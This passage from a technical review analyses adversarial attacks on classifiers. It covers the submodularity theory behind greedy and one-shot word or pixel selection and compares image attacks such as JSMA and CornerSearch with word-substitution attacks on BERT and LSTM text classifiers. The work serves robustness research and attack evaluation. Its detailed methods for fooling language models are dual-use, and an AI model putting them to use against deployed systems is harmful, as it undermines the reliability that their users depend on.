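The $1/k$ bound can be almost exact. Suppose ten changes are duplicates, worth 1 whether the attacker makes one of them or all ten. In text, they might be ten ways of breaking the same phrase. Nine other changes are worth 0.99 each and don't interact with any other change. With $k = 10$, the ranking puts the ten duplicates on top, so one-shot combination gains 1. Greedy search takes one duplicate, after which the others add nothing, and then takes the nine separate changes, gaining $1 + 9 \times 0.99 = 9.91$.

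Fixed-order search can avoid this problem if it discards changes that don't help, as TextFooler does. It would try all ten duplicates, keep one, and move on to the nine useful changes. But if each duplicate after the first added even 0.001, the search would keep all ten and reach its limit of ten changes with a total gain of 1.009.

Lazy greedy search, a method from the 1970s, can find the greedy result with fewer queries. Moon, An and Song (2019) use it in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*. It starts with the same single tests as the ranking. Under submodularity, an old score may be too high but never too low, so the searcher rescores only the change at the top of the list. If that change still beats the old scores of all the others, it must be the best choice. With the ten duplicates, lazy search takes 19 queries for the ranking, nine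 to find that the spare duplicates are worthless, and nine to confirm the separate changes, for a total of 37, compared with 145 for ordinary greedy search. In the worst case, lazy search saves no queries. If $f$ is not submodular, it can also miss a change whose value has risen, because that change stays at the bottom of the list with its old score.

Taking the top $k$ is crude, but one-shot combination is also limited by having only one round of scoring. *Submodular Maximization with Nearly Optimal Approximation, Adaptivity and Query Complexity* (2018) cites a result by Balkanski and Singer about searches that send queries in rounds, choosing all the queries in a round before seeing any of that round's answers. For $n$ changes, no method can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum in about $\log n / \log\log n$ rounds. Even testing many large sets in a single round would therefore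 not give one-shot combination such a guarantee.

*Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time* (Ene and Nguyễn, 2018) gives an algorithm that comes within $\epsilon$ of the greedy guarantee in a number of rounds proportional to $\ln n / \epsilon^2$. This matters mainly for very large problems, because with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ is already 100, whereas ordinary greedy search needs only ten rounds to choose ten changes. Sakaue's simpler multi-stage methods add several changes per round before rescoring. In his experiments, which were not attacks, they ran faster than greedy methods but found slightly worse solutions.

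### When changes help each other

Suppose that an input has 100 features, changing any one feature alone has no effect, and exactly one pair of changes makes the model fail. Ranking can't help, and greedy search has to pick its first change arbitrarily, so it has a 2% chance of picking one of the right two. If the searcher can change at most two features per query and has no other clue, finding the pair may take up to $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ queries.

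Many functions are not submodular but come close. The submodularity ratio, used in *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) to analyse how statisticians select variables, measures how close. It is the largest $\gamma$ such that, for all sets $A$ and $B$ with no change in common,

$$\sum_{i \in B} \big[f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A)\big] \;\ge\; \gamma\,\big[f(A \cup B) - f(A)\big]$$

The left side adds up the gains from making each change in $B$ separately after $A$, and the right side contains the gain from making them all together. For a monotone function, $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 exactly when the function is submodular. For the hidden pair, $\gamma$ is 0.

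Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, show that picking the top $k$ variables by their individual scores achieves at least $\gamma/k$ of the optimum, against $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ for greedy search. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, extend curvature to functions that are not submodular and prove a greedy guarantee of $\frac{1}{c}(1 - e^{-c\gamma})$. They also construct functions that show it cannot be improved. With their version of curvature, the argument used above for one-shot combination gives the larger of $\gamma/k$ and $\gamma(1-c)$. For $k = 10$ the guaranteed shares are:

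| Submodularity ratio $\gamma$ | Curvature $c$ | Greedy search | One-shot combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 79% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% | 5% |
| 0 | any | 0% | 0% |

These guarantees are for the worst case, and actual results can be much better. In the example with A, B, C and D, the single effects of C and D sum to 1 and their joint effect is 6, so $\gamma$ is at most 1/6. If curvature is 1, the guarantee is at most about 15% of the optimum, but greedy search gains 3.5 out of 6, or 58%.

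An attacker also can't easily determine $\gamma$. Computing it exactly means comparing every pair of sets $A$ and $B$, which is far more work than trying every combination of changes. Testing a sample of sets can show that $\gamma$ is low but never that it is high.

### Which classifiers qualify?

Lei and colleagues offer two theorems about neural networks for text. The first concerns a simplified convolutional network, without dropout (random switching-off of units) or a softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities). Such a network slides a set of filters along the text, keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in it, and takes a weighted sum of these maxima. The theorem has four conditions:

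- The windows of words that the filters read do not overlap.
- The output weights are not negative.
- The activation function, which each filter applies to its weighted input, never decreases.
- Every permitted replacement raises each filter's response or leaves it unchanged.

A new response adds only the amount by which it exceeds the current maximum, and that amount can only shrink as the maximum grows. The classifier that detects cues works the same way.

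However, these conditions are not quite sufficient, because the proof treats a window of several words as one feature. If the attacker can change two words in a window separately, a ReLU filter can compute $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is the AND pattern again.

The theorem can also fail when a word has more than one substitute. Suppose filters a, b, c and d have output weight 1 and filter e has weight 3. Word 1 has two substitutes, one that triggers a, b, c and d and another that triggers only e. Word 2 can trigger a and b, and word 3 can trigger c and d. The best score is 4 with word 1 changed, 5 with words 1 and 2 or words 1 and 3, and 7 with all three. Changing word 3 therefore adds 1 to the score if only word 1 has been changed, but 2 if words 1 and 2 have both been changed, which breaks submodularity. The theorem holds if each window is one word long and each word has one substitute,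 but a network with one-word windows can't recognise a phrase such as "not good".

The second theorem concerns a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a hidden state $h_t$ after each one:

$$h_t = \phi(w h_{t-1} + m^\top v_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $v_{t-1}$ is the vector of the word just read, and the classifier's output is $y h_T$, a multiple of the final state. The set function is submodular if the hidden state is a single number, $w$ and $y$ are positive, and the activation $\phi$ is non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases. This still holds when a word has several possible substitutes, because the best one is always the one with the largest $m^\top v$, regardless of which other words are changed.

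The condition on $\phi$ excludes the usual activation functions, because ReLU gets steeper at zero and tanh and sigmoid are concave only for positive inputs. The restriction to one hidden number is just as severe, since the recurrent classifier in Lei and colleagues' experiments had 512 hidden units.

Neither theorem applies to transformers, the networks behind BERT and modern large language models. In a transformer, each word's representation depends on the other words through attention, which multiplies quantities computed from different words. Replacing one word can therefore increase or decrease the attention another word receives. Transformers also have many hidden dimensions and both positive and negative weights. These differences don't prove that a particular attack on a transformer will involve positive interactions, but the theorems give no reason to expect that it won't.

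### Tests on actual attacks

Moon and colleagues attacked image classifiers by moving every pixel up or down by a fixed amount and searching for the best set of pixels to move up. They show that this problem is not always submodular, using an example with two pixels, each at −1 or +1, and a loss of $\log(1 + e^{x_1 + x_2})$. Starting with both at −1, raising either pixel adds 0.57, and then raising the other adds 1.43. But the loss always rises with $x_1 + x_2$, so this violation comes only from the scale of the score and would not cause errors in a ranking.

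They then tried the searches on 100 images from CIFAR-10, using a network trained to resist attacks. Greedy search reached about the same loss as projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. Local search, which can also remove pixels from the set, did slightly better. This suggests that greedy search works well on this network, although the comparison is with another attack, not with the true optimum.

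The full attack combines lazy scoring with local search. It begins with blocks of pixels and splits them into smaller ones if necessary. It succeeded on 48.0% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using an average of 1,261 queries. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 47.2%, and the best competing black-box attack on 38.6%. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, the full attack succeeded on 98.5% of images with an average of 722 queries.

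For text, Liu and colleagues tested submodularity on BERT with a film review. One substitution raised the probability of the "negative" label by 0.00000292 on the original text, but by 0.00000477 once "cinema" had replaced another word. Unlike the violation in the two-pixel example, this one remains on the log-odds scale, where the gains are 0.11 and 0.16. Submodularity can therefore fail on a real transformer. But this is a single case in which the probability stayed near 0.003%, so it doesn't show how often violations are large enough to spoil an attack.

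Liu and colleagues also compared greedy search with a local search that can undo a substitution or exchange it for another. Greedy search consistently succeeded less often. This could be partly because substitutes for the same word compete with each other, since greedy search needed to exchange $a$ for $b$ in the earlier example. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of positive interactions.

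Both papers prove guarantees for local search that don't require submodularity. In the version by Moon and colleagues, if $S$ is the set that local search finds,

$$2f(S) + f(V \setminus S) \;\ge\; f(S^*) - \xi\,I_{\max}$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the largest positive interaction between two changes in any context, or zero if there is none, and $\xi$ is a count that grows with the number of changes. If $I_{\max}$ is zero, either $S$ or its complement achieves at least a third of the optimum. But the penalty grows quickly. With 200 available changes, and two sets of ten with none in common, $\xi$ is 1,890. An interaction of just 0.001 in probability then gives a penalty of 1.89, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the inequality guarantees nothing.

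*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) relies on weak submodularity, the condition that $\gamma$ is above zero. Its search keeps the most sensitive features and repeatedly re-estimates how much changing each one would help. Elenberg and colleagues show that if $f(S)$ is the best value of a smooth, strongly concave function when only the inputs in $S$ may vary, then $\gamma$ is at least the ratio of the function's smallest curvature to its largest, and therefore above zero (curvature here means how sharply the function bends). Regression problems often meet this condition. A deep network's score is generally not concave in its inputs, so this result alone doesn't guarantee that $\gamma$ is above zero for an attack on one.

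## How well does it work on images?

Sparse attacks on images try to change as few pixels as possible. The best-known ones score pixels one at a time, but then rescore after each change or try many combinations. Their success rates reflect these extra steps as well as the ranking, so they don't show how well an attack would work if it scored pixels once and changed the top-ranked ones together.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

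In 2015, Papernot and colleagues published an attack that later became known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. It is a white-box attack with a chosen target class, and it starts from the forward derivative, their name for the table of derivatives $\partial F_j / \partial x_i$ of every class score $j$ with respect to every input feature $i$. For MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, the table has 10 × 784 entries.

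The chain rule fills in the table layer by layer. If layer $k$ has output $H_k$, weights $W_k$, biases $b_k$ and activation function $\phi$, then

$$\frac{\partial H_k}{\partial x_i} = \phi'\big(W_k H_{k-1} + b_k\big) \odot \left(W_k \frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training a network also uses derivatives, but those are derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input varies.

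To turn the table into a ranking for target class $t$, let

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

so that $a_i$ is the effect of brightening pixel $i$ on the target class and $b_i$ is its effect on all the other classes combined. The saliency of the pixel is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

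The first line holds the saliency map's two sign conditions. A second map with the signs reversed finds pixels to darken.

This product does not estimate the single effect. A pixel with $a = 5$ and $b = -0.1$ raises the target's lead over the other classes combined by 5.1 per unit of brightness, but its saliency is 0.5. A pixel with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ raises that lead by only 2 and has a saliency of 1.

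As the section on assumptions mentioned, few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs instead:

$$S_{pq} = (a_p + a_q)\,|b_p + b_q| \qquad \text{if } a_p + a_q > 0 \text{ and } b_p + b_q < 0$$

An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and JSMA scores them all from the same 7,840 derivatives. Multiplying out a pair's score gives cross terms such as $a_p b_q$, but these don't measure interactions, because each factor is the derivative for one pixel with the other held fixed. A pair can therefore score high even if the two changes cancel when made together, and a pair whose changes work only in combination can score zero.

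The full attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the forward derivative on the image as altered so far.
2. Find the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the list of candidates.
4. Stop if the classifier outputs the target class or the cap is reached.

This is greedy search with gradient scores and no way to undo a choice.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on 30,000 MNIST images with nine target classes each, making 270,000 attacks, of which 97.10% succeeded. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. The successful ones changed 4.02% on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels, which is 16 rounds of the loop. Each attack took less than a second. Online volunteers could still classify about 90% of the altered digits correctly when no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits.

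Darkening pixels worked much less well, with a success rate of 64.7%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels takes information away, which makes it harder for the network to find evidence for another digit.

The scores on the unaltered image also helped predict which attacks would be hard. For each image and target, Papernot and colleagues computed the share of pixel pairs that met both sign conditions at the start. When few pairs did, the attack tended to need more changes or fail more often. They also tried predictors based on second derivatives, which, unlike single-feature derivatives, include interactions between pixels, but found the simple count accurate enough. This supports using single-feature derivatives as a rough guide to difficulty, but doesn't show whether they identify the best set of pixels.

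### Does it need the pairs?

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that changes the single pixel with the highest saliency in each round, instead of a pair. The paper reports that pairs gave better results for its own improved attack, but gives no figures for the difference.

Pairs may not matter much in themselves. Papernot and colleagues took derivatives of the network's raw class scores because the softmax step produced extreme values. If an attacker uses the probabilities instead, they sum to 1, so any gain for the target class is an equal loss for the others, and $b_i = -a_i$ for every pixel. The two sign conditions then become one, and the pair score becomes $(a_p + a_q)^2$. The best pair is the two pixels with the largest derivatives, so ranking the 784 pixels individually finds the same pair as searching all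 306,936 pairs.

Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, ran both versions, although they did not draw this connection. For each image, they counted the changes needed to reach whichever target class was easiest. Both versions succeeded on every image in these tests:

| Data | Features changed, using probabilities | Features changed, using raw scores |
|---|---|---|
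| MNIST | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (grey images of clothing) | 17.5 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 42.2 |

The version in which pairs amount to a single-pixel ranking needed only slightly more than a third as many changes as the other. The two versions also measure different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairs. But it suggests that the choice of score matters more than whether the attack considers pixels singly or in pairs.

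Wiyatno and Xu also attacked classifiers that had undergone defensive distillation, a form of retraining that pushes the derivatives of the probabilities towards zero. The probability version of the attack then succeeded on only 0.1% of MNIST images and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images, while the raw-score version still succeeded on all of them. The probability version failed because the derivatives it uses to rank features were close to zero, not because the classifiers were harder to fool.

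Combey and colleagues improved the raw-score version by changing how it weighs the classes. Suppose a classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, class 2 a probability of 0.49, class 3 a probability of 0.01, and the rest nothing. An attacker aiming for class 2 needs to lower class 1. JSMA's sum $b_i$ gives equal weight to every class except the target, including those that already have a probability of zero and can't fall any further. With $Z_k$ for the raw scores, the derivative of the target's log-probability shows what the weights should be:

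$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The weighted attack's saliency map counts each rival class in proportion to its current probability. The Taylor attack does the same, but also multiplies each derivative by how far the pixel can still move before it reaches full brightness. The product is a first-order estimate of the effect of moving the pixel that far, so a nearly white pixel no longer ranks high just because its derivative is large.

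| Attack | Success, MNIST | Pixels changed, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Features changed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

These are averages over successful attacks on test images. Neither improvement adds information about interactions between features, yet better single-feature scores removed most of JSMA's failures in this test. Much of its failure rate therefore came from poor single-feature scores.

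JSMA's 87.34% is also well below the 97.10% in the original paper. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their more accurate classifier. When they trained another classifier with about the same accuracy as the original, JSMA succeeded on 96.7% of attacks. Their two networks had the same design and were trained on the same digits, yet the success rates differed by nine points, which suggests that the original 97% is not a property of the method itself.

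### FastJSMA

JSMA's computation grows with the square of the number of pixels because it compares all pairs. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full table of derivatives with two gradients, one for lowering the current class and one for raising the others. It scales and adds these gradients to get one score per pixel, then changes pixels one at a time. The attack has no target class but tries several candidate classes in turn to steer the gradient.

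By changing eight pixels per image on CIFAR-10, FastJSMA succeeded on 43.98% of images, compared with 43.79% for an untargeted JSMA, and took 2.9% as long. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it succeeded slightly more often than JSMA and took 1.2% as long. JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FastJSMA succeeded on 54.89% of images there by changing 196 pixels, compared with 2.97% when the pixels were chosen at random.

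FastJSMA nearly tied JSMA on CIFAR-10 by trying up to ten candidate classes. With only one, its success rate was 35.2%, more than eight points below JSMA's, so the near tie does not mean that single pixels rank as well as pairs. The weighted attack, which uses pairs, reached 51.56% in the same test. These rates are shares of the whole test set, so they seem to include some images that the classifier got wrong from the start.

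FastJSMA may be close to one-shot combination. Gao and colleagues describe changing one pixel per iteration, but they count only two gradient calculations when analyzing the computation required. Raising the number of pixels from 2 to 50 also increased the running time by less than a third, and it should have risen far more if the attack recomputed its gradients after every pixel. If so, changing more pixels from a ranking made once or nearly once raised success from 26.0% with two pixels to 69.5% with 50.

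### SparseFool

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, rank features somewhere other than the original image. Their attack first uses an existing method, DeepFool, to find a nearby point $x_B$ on the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. Reaching $x_B$ usually means changing almost every pixel slightly. Close to $x_B$ the boundary is nearly flat, so a plane approximates it:

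$$w^T (x - x_B) = 0$$

The vector $w$ is the difference between the gradients of the two classes at $x_B$. SparseFool goes back to the original image and takes the feature with the largest $|w_d|$. If it is free to move far enough, changing it by

$$\frac{|w^T (x - x_B)|}{|w_d|}$$

reaches the plane. If the feature hits the end of its permitted range first, the attack leaves it there and moves on to the next largest weight.

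This fixed ranking assumes that the effects of changing individual pixels add up, as they do when the boundary is flat. Modas and colleagues expected one pass to be enough, but often it wasn't, because a large change to a few pixels moves the image to where the boundary curves away from the plane used to approximate it. SparseFool then finds a new boundary point from the altered image, computes a new ranking, and repeats.

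The limits on pixel values make a large difference. An earlier approach that ignored them fooled an ImageNet classifier almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but once Modas and colleagues clipped the values to the valid range, it succeeded only 13% of the time. SparseFool builds the limits into each step, but it still ranks pixels by weight alone, so a pixel that is already close to its limit can come first and contribute almost nothing. This order minimises the total change needed to reach the plane, which is SparseFool's stated objective, but it doesn't always minimise the number of pixels changed.

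In tests by Modas and colleagues, JSMA changed 2.9 times as many pixels as SparseFool on MNIST and took 4.7 times as long. On CIFAR-10, it changed 2.4 times as many and took 15.5 times as long. They gave JSMA a random target class and counted any wrong answer as a success, but JSMA still chose its changes to reach that class, which could be distant, while SparseFool aimed for the nearest boundary.

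### CornerSearch

CornerSearch, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019), is the image attack closest to one-at-a-time ranking as this report describes it. It is a black-box attack that needs the raw score of each class. It measures the effect of each single change directly instead of estimating it from gradients.

For a colour image, the attack changes one pixel at a time, trying each of the eight colours in which red, green and blue are either at zero or full strength. For a grey image, it tries black and white. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this first round takes 8,192 queries. If one of these changes makes the classifier fail, the attack stops.

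Otherwise, it ranks the changes. For a rival class $r$ and the current class $c$, it sorts the altered images $z$ by the gap

$$f_r(z) - f_c(z)$$

where $f$ is the raw score. Each rival class gets its own ranking, and one more ranking uses whichever rival scores highest. The gap is a better guide than the score of one class because it measures what decides the prediction.

CornerSearch then draws $k$ changes at random from the top $N$ of a ranking and applies them together. The change at rank $i$ has probability

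$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

on each draw. This is the same as picking two of the $N$ changes at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the higher rank. With $N = 100$, the top change has a probability of 1.99% and the last a probability of 0.01%, and three-quarters of all draws come from the top half. The attack draws up to 1,000 sets from each ranking, starting with $k = 2$ and raising $k$ by one until a set works or $k$ reaches its limit.

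### What sampling protects against

One-shot combination tests only one set of size $k$, so if the two top-ranked changes are redundant, it doesn't try another set of that size. Random sampling tests many other sets of high-ranked changes. Each query measures the joint effect of a whole set, so there is no need to identify which changes are redundant or cancel each other.

Suppose that only the changes at ranks 3 and 7 work together. With $k = 2$ and $N = 100$, one draw picks this pair with a probability of 0.073%, so 1,000 draws find it about 52% of the time. If the pair were at ranks 60 and 80 instead, 1,000 draws would find it about 6% of the time. Larger sets are more likely to include both changes. With $k = 10$, 1,000 draws include the pair at ranks 60 and 80 at least once about 94% of the time, but always with other changes that may spoil the effect.

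Sampling never tries a change outside the top $N$. On CIFAR-10, the top 100 is 1.2% of the 8,192 changes. Two pixels in an AND pattern would normally rank far below that, so sampling would miss them. It protects against a wrong order or redundancy near the top of the ranking, but no further down.

Croce and Hein considered repeating the one-pixel tests after each change, as greedy search does, but rejected this because it takes too much computation and depends too much on early choices. On CIFAR-10, it is doubtful that sampling saves queries. There are ten rankings, so sampling takes up to 10,000 queries for each value of $k$, while a step of greedy search would take about 8,200. Sampling clearly saves queries on larger images, such as those in Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine. These images have 50,176 pixels, so a greedy step would take about 400,000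 queries, while sampling takes at most 9,000 per value of $k$. An attack that succeeds at 50 pixels therefore needs up to about 840,000 queries, compared with about 20 million for greedy search.

The randomness has little effect on the results. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the success rate varied by about a tenth of a percentage point and the median number of pixels did not change.

### The comparison with other attacks

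Croce and Hein attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those that the classifier already got wrong. Two of the other attacks start with a successful change and then reduce the number of pixels it alters. The Pointwise Attack, which is also black-box, gradually restores pixels. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which is white-box, finds a change to the whole image, drops the pixels that matter least, and solves the problem again with those that remain.

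| Attack | Success, MNIST | Median pixels, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Median pixels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 97.38% | 7 | 99.56% | 2 |
| Pointwise | 92.35% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| JSMA | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |

CornerSearch's median of 2 pixels, against 47 for JSMA, is striking for such a simple method, but the ranking alone doesn't explain the gap. CornerSearch tests the full colour change instead of relying on a slope at the starting point, as JSMA does. It can also choose from eight colours for each pixel, while standard JSMA only raises values, and it accepts any wrong class instead of aiming for one. JSMA's results also depend heavily on its settings. Wiyatno and Xu's tests, which used another classifier, gave averages of 15.5 and 42.2 features under different settings.

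CornerSearch tries thousands of combinations of its top-ranked changes. Croce and Hein do not report how often applying just the top $k$ changes would have worked, so we can't tell from their results how much of its success comes from the ranking. The Pointwise Attack needs no initial ranking, yet its median is within one pixel of CornerSearch's on both datasets. It took 22 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 3.6 for CornerSearch, so the ranking may have helped more with speed than with reducing the number of pixels changed.

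The CIFAR-10 result is also a weak test of the independence assumption. At least half of the successful attacks needed only one or two pixels, so there was little to combine.

On Restricted ImageNet, a harder test, CornerSearch succeeded on 93.26% of 89 images with a median of 50 pixels changed, and SparseFool succeeded on all of them with a median of 101. CornerSearch, which searched up to 1,000 pixels, failed on six images. Its median leaves out those six, which are presumably among the hardest, so the two medians are not directly comparable. Comparing success rates at the same pixel limit avoids this problem. With at most 100 pixels changed, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of images and SparseFool on 49.4%, a difference of 13 images.

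CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool on these images, at 953 seconds per image against 17. It is slower partly because it has only black-box access, whereas SparseFool can use gradients. SparseFool minimises the total amount of change, so comparing the methods by the number of pixels changed puts it at a disadvantage.

### When each change has to be small

A pixel with an extreme colour is easy to spot in a blue sky, so Croce and Hein also tested a version of CornerSearch that can only brighten or darken pixels, and that limits each change according to how much the surrounding colours vary. They compared it with a gradient attack that adjusts many pixels together under the same limits. The gradient attack succeeded more often, but CornerSearch usually changed fewer pixels.

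Croce and Hein suggest that the gradient attack may benefit from moving neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, one brighter and one darker, to create contrast. CornerSearch doesn't consider how pixels relate in space, so it would find such a pattern only by chance. This is plausibly a useful interaction that testing pixels one at a time misses, although Croce and Hein did not measure it. The attacks also differ in other ways. For example, the gradient attack always changes as many pixels as it is allowed to.

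Measurements inside one network show why pixels that are far apart might also interact. Successful CornerSearch attacks on CIFAR-10 changed an average of 0.21% of the input values, but 19.45% of the units in the last hidden layer. Changes to distant pixels can therefore reach many of the same units. Whether their effects add up there depends on what those units compute.

### Choosing the pixels together

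Several newer attacks don't give each pixel its own fixed score. Sparse-RS, a 2020 black-box attack by Croce, Hein and others, starts with a random set of $k$ pixels, randomly swaps some of them for others, and keeps the new set if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake, so each query measures the pixels' joint effect. The 2024 white-box attack σ-zero runs gradient descent on the whole image, using a smooth approximation of the number of changed pixels.

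Croce and Hein's gradient attack for sparse changes is an intermediate case. It takes a gradient step on all pixels, keeps the $k$ whose changes matter most, restores the rest, and repeats. Because it ranks the pixels again after every joint step, a pixel that it dropped can return. On MNIST it was the strongest attack they tested when it could change four or more pixels, and on CIFAR-10 it came close to CornerSearch, taking 0.19 seconds per image for each value of $k$. On Restricted ImageNet, however, it succeeded on only 39.3% of images when allowed to change 100 pixels, fewer than either SparseFool or CornerSearch, so joint updates do not always find a better set.

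Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoAdversary*, object to the usual practice of scoring pixels by a hand-made rule and attacking them in a separate step. They train a small network during the attack to decide which values to change. It takes the current changes $\delta$ to all values and produces a mask $m$ with an entry between 0 and 1 for each value. The attack minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x + \delta \odot m) + \lambda \frac{\lVert m \rVert_1}{n}$$

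where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the classifier gives the target class, $n$ is the number of values, and the second term penalises a mask that lets many changes through. As the attack proceeds, it forces the entries of the mask towards exactly 0 or 1. Whether a value stays in the set therefore depends on how useful it is alongside the others.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with random target classes and a limit on how far each value could move, counting the three colour channels of a pixel separately:

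| Attack | Success, limit 8/255 | Values changed | Success, limit 16/255 | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 78.9% | 440.8 | 97.3% | 247.7 |
| GreedyFool | 100% | 486.2 | 100% | 238.3 |
| AutoAdversary | 100% | 320.1 | 100% | 131.3 |

GreedyFool adds pixels according to their gradients and how visible a change would be, then greedily removes the unnecessary ones. At the looser limit, AutoAdversary changed a little over half as many values as either of the other methods. On ImageNet at the limit of 8/255, AutoAdversary changed 5,592 values on average, while GreedyFool changed 12,455. AutoAdversary was slower than GreedyFool on both datasets, taking 14.6 seconds per image versus 2.2 on CIFAR-10, and 127 seconds versus 99 on ImageNet.

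Optimising the changes and the mask together does not explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues tested a version that still optimised everything jointly but had no small network and computed the mask directly from the changes. At the limit of 8/255, it succeeded on 91.8% of images and changed 462.9 values, a higher success rate than JSMA's but slightly more changes. They blame the way this version computes its mask, which in effect rules out negative changes.

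## How well does it work on text?

Tests on text isolate the effect of the ranking better than tests on images do, because researchers have compared the same attack with the words in ranked order and in random order.

### A short review, step by step

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A touching story, beautifully acted" a probability of 0.95 of being positive. Word importance ranking starts by scoring each content word on the original text. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

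| Word | Drop when deleted | Drop when masked | Largest drop from one substitute | Masking drop × substitute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| touching | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| beautifully | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| acted | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| story | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The last column is PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), the combined score from the 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues. The table leaves out the gradient ranking, which in these tests ranks words by the length of their gradient vectors. Roth and colleagues also list some rarer scores. One uses the model's attention weights. Another, from the 2018 attack DeepWordBug, gives the model only the text before a word and measures how much the output changes when that word is added.

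The deletion ranking puts "touching" first. The search tries each permitted substitute for it and chooses "affecting", which lowers the probability the most, to 0.90. It then tries the substitutes for "beautifully" in the altered review. "Prettily" was the best of these in the original text, but "handsomely" works better alongside "affecting" and lowers the probability to 0.45, so the classifier misclassifies the review. With PWWS, the search would have started with "beautifully", because that word's substitutes have more effect than those of "touching".

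Only the ranking of the words relies on the independence assumption. The search chose "handsomely" by measuring its effect with "affecting" already in place, so that choice accounts for any interaction between the two. Interactions can still put a useful word too far down the ranking. They can also make an early replacement work poorly with later ones, and the search never goes back to change it.

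In practice, the order in which this search changes words affects whether it succeeds, partly because attacks require a minimum similarity to the original text. Each change reduces the similarity, so a search that starts with the wrong words can reach the limit before the classifier fails. If effects added up exactly and the attacker could change any number of words, the search would eventually make the same replacements in any order, and a better ranking would only mean fewer changes.

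### Ranked order against random order

Yoo and colleagues published the main comparison of search methods for text attacks in 2020. Earlier papers had often introduced a new search together with a new set of permitted substitutes, so a higher success rate could have come from either. Yoo and colleagues tested every search method with the same substitutes and constraints.

The attacked models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order. Both classified Yelp reviews and single-sentence film reviews as positive or negative. BERT also classified sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The samples were 1,000 Yelp reviews, 1,000 SNLI pairs and 500 film reviews.

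The substitutes came from three sources:

- **Embeddings:** the nearest neighbours of a word in a space of word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms close together.
- **HowNet:** a database that describes words by smaller units of meaning.
- **WordNet:** a database of English words and their synonyms.

Every substitute had to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity. The search could change each word only once and could not change function words. Five pairings of model and dataset, each tested with three sources of substitutes, gave 15 comparisons.

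The results for BERT on Yelp with WordNet substitutes were:

| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Ranked by gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 9.1% |
| Ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| Ranked by masking | 55.3% | 232 | 9.0% |
| Ranked by PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
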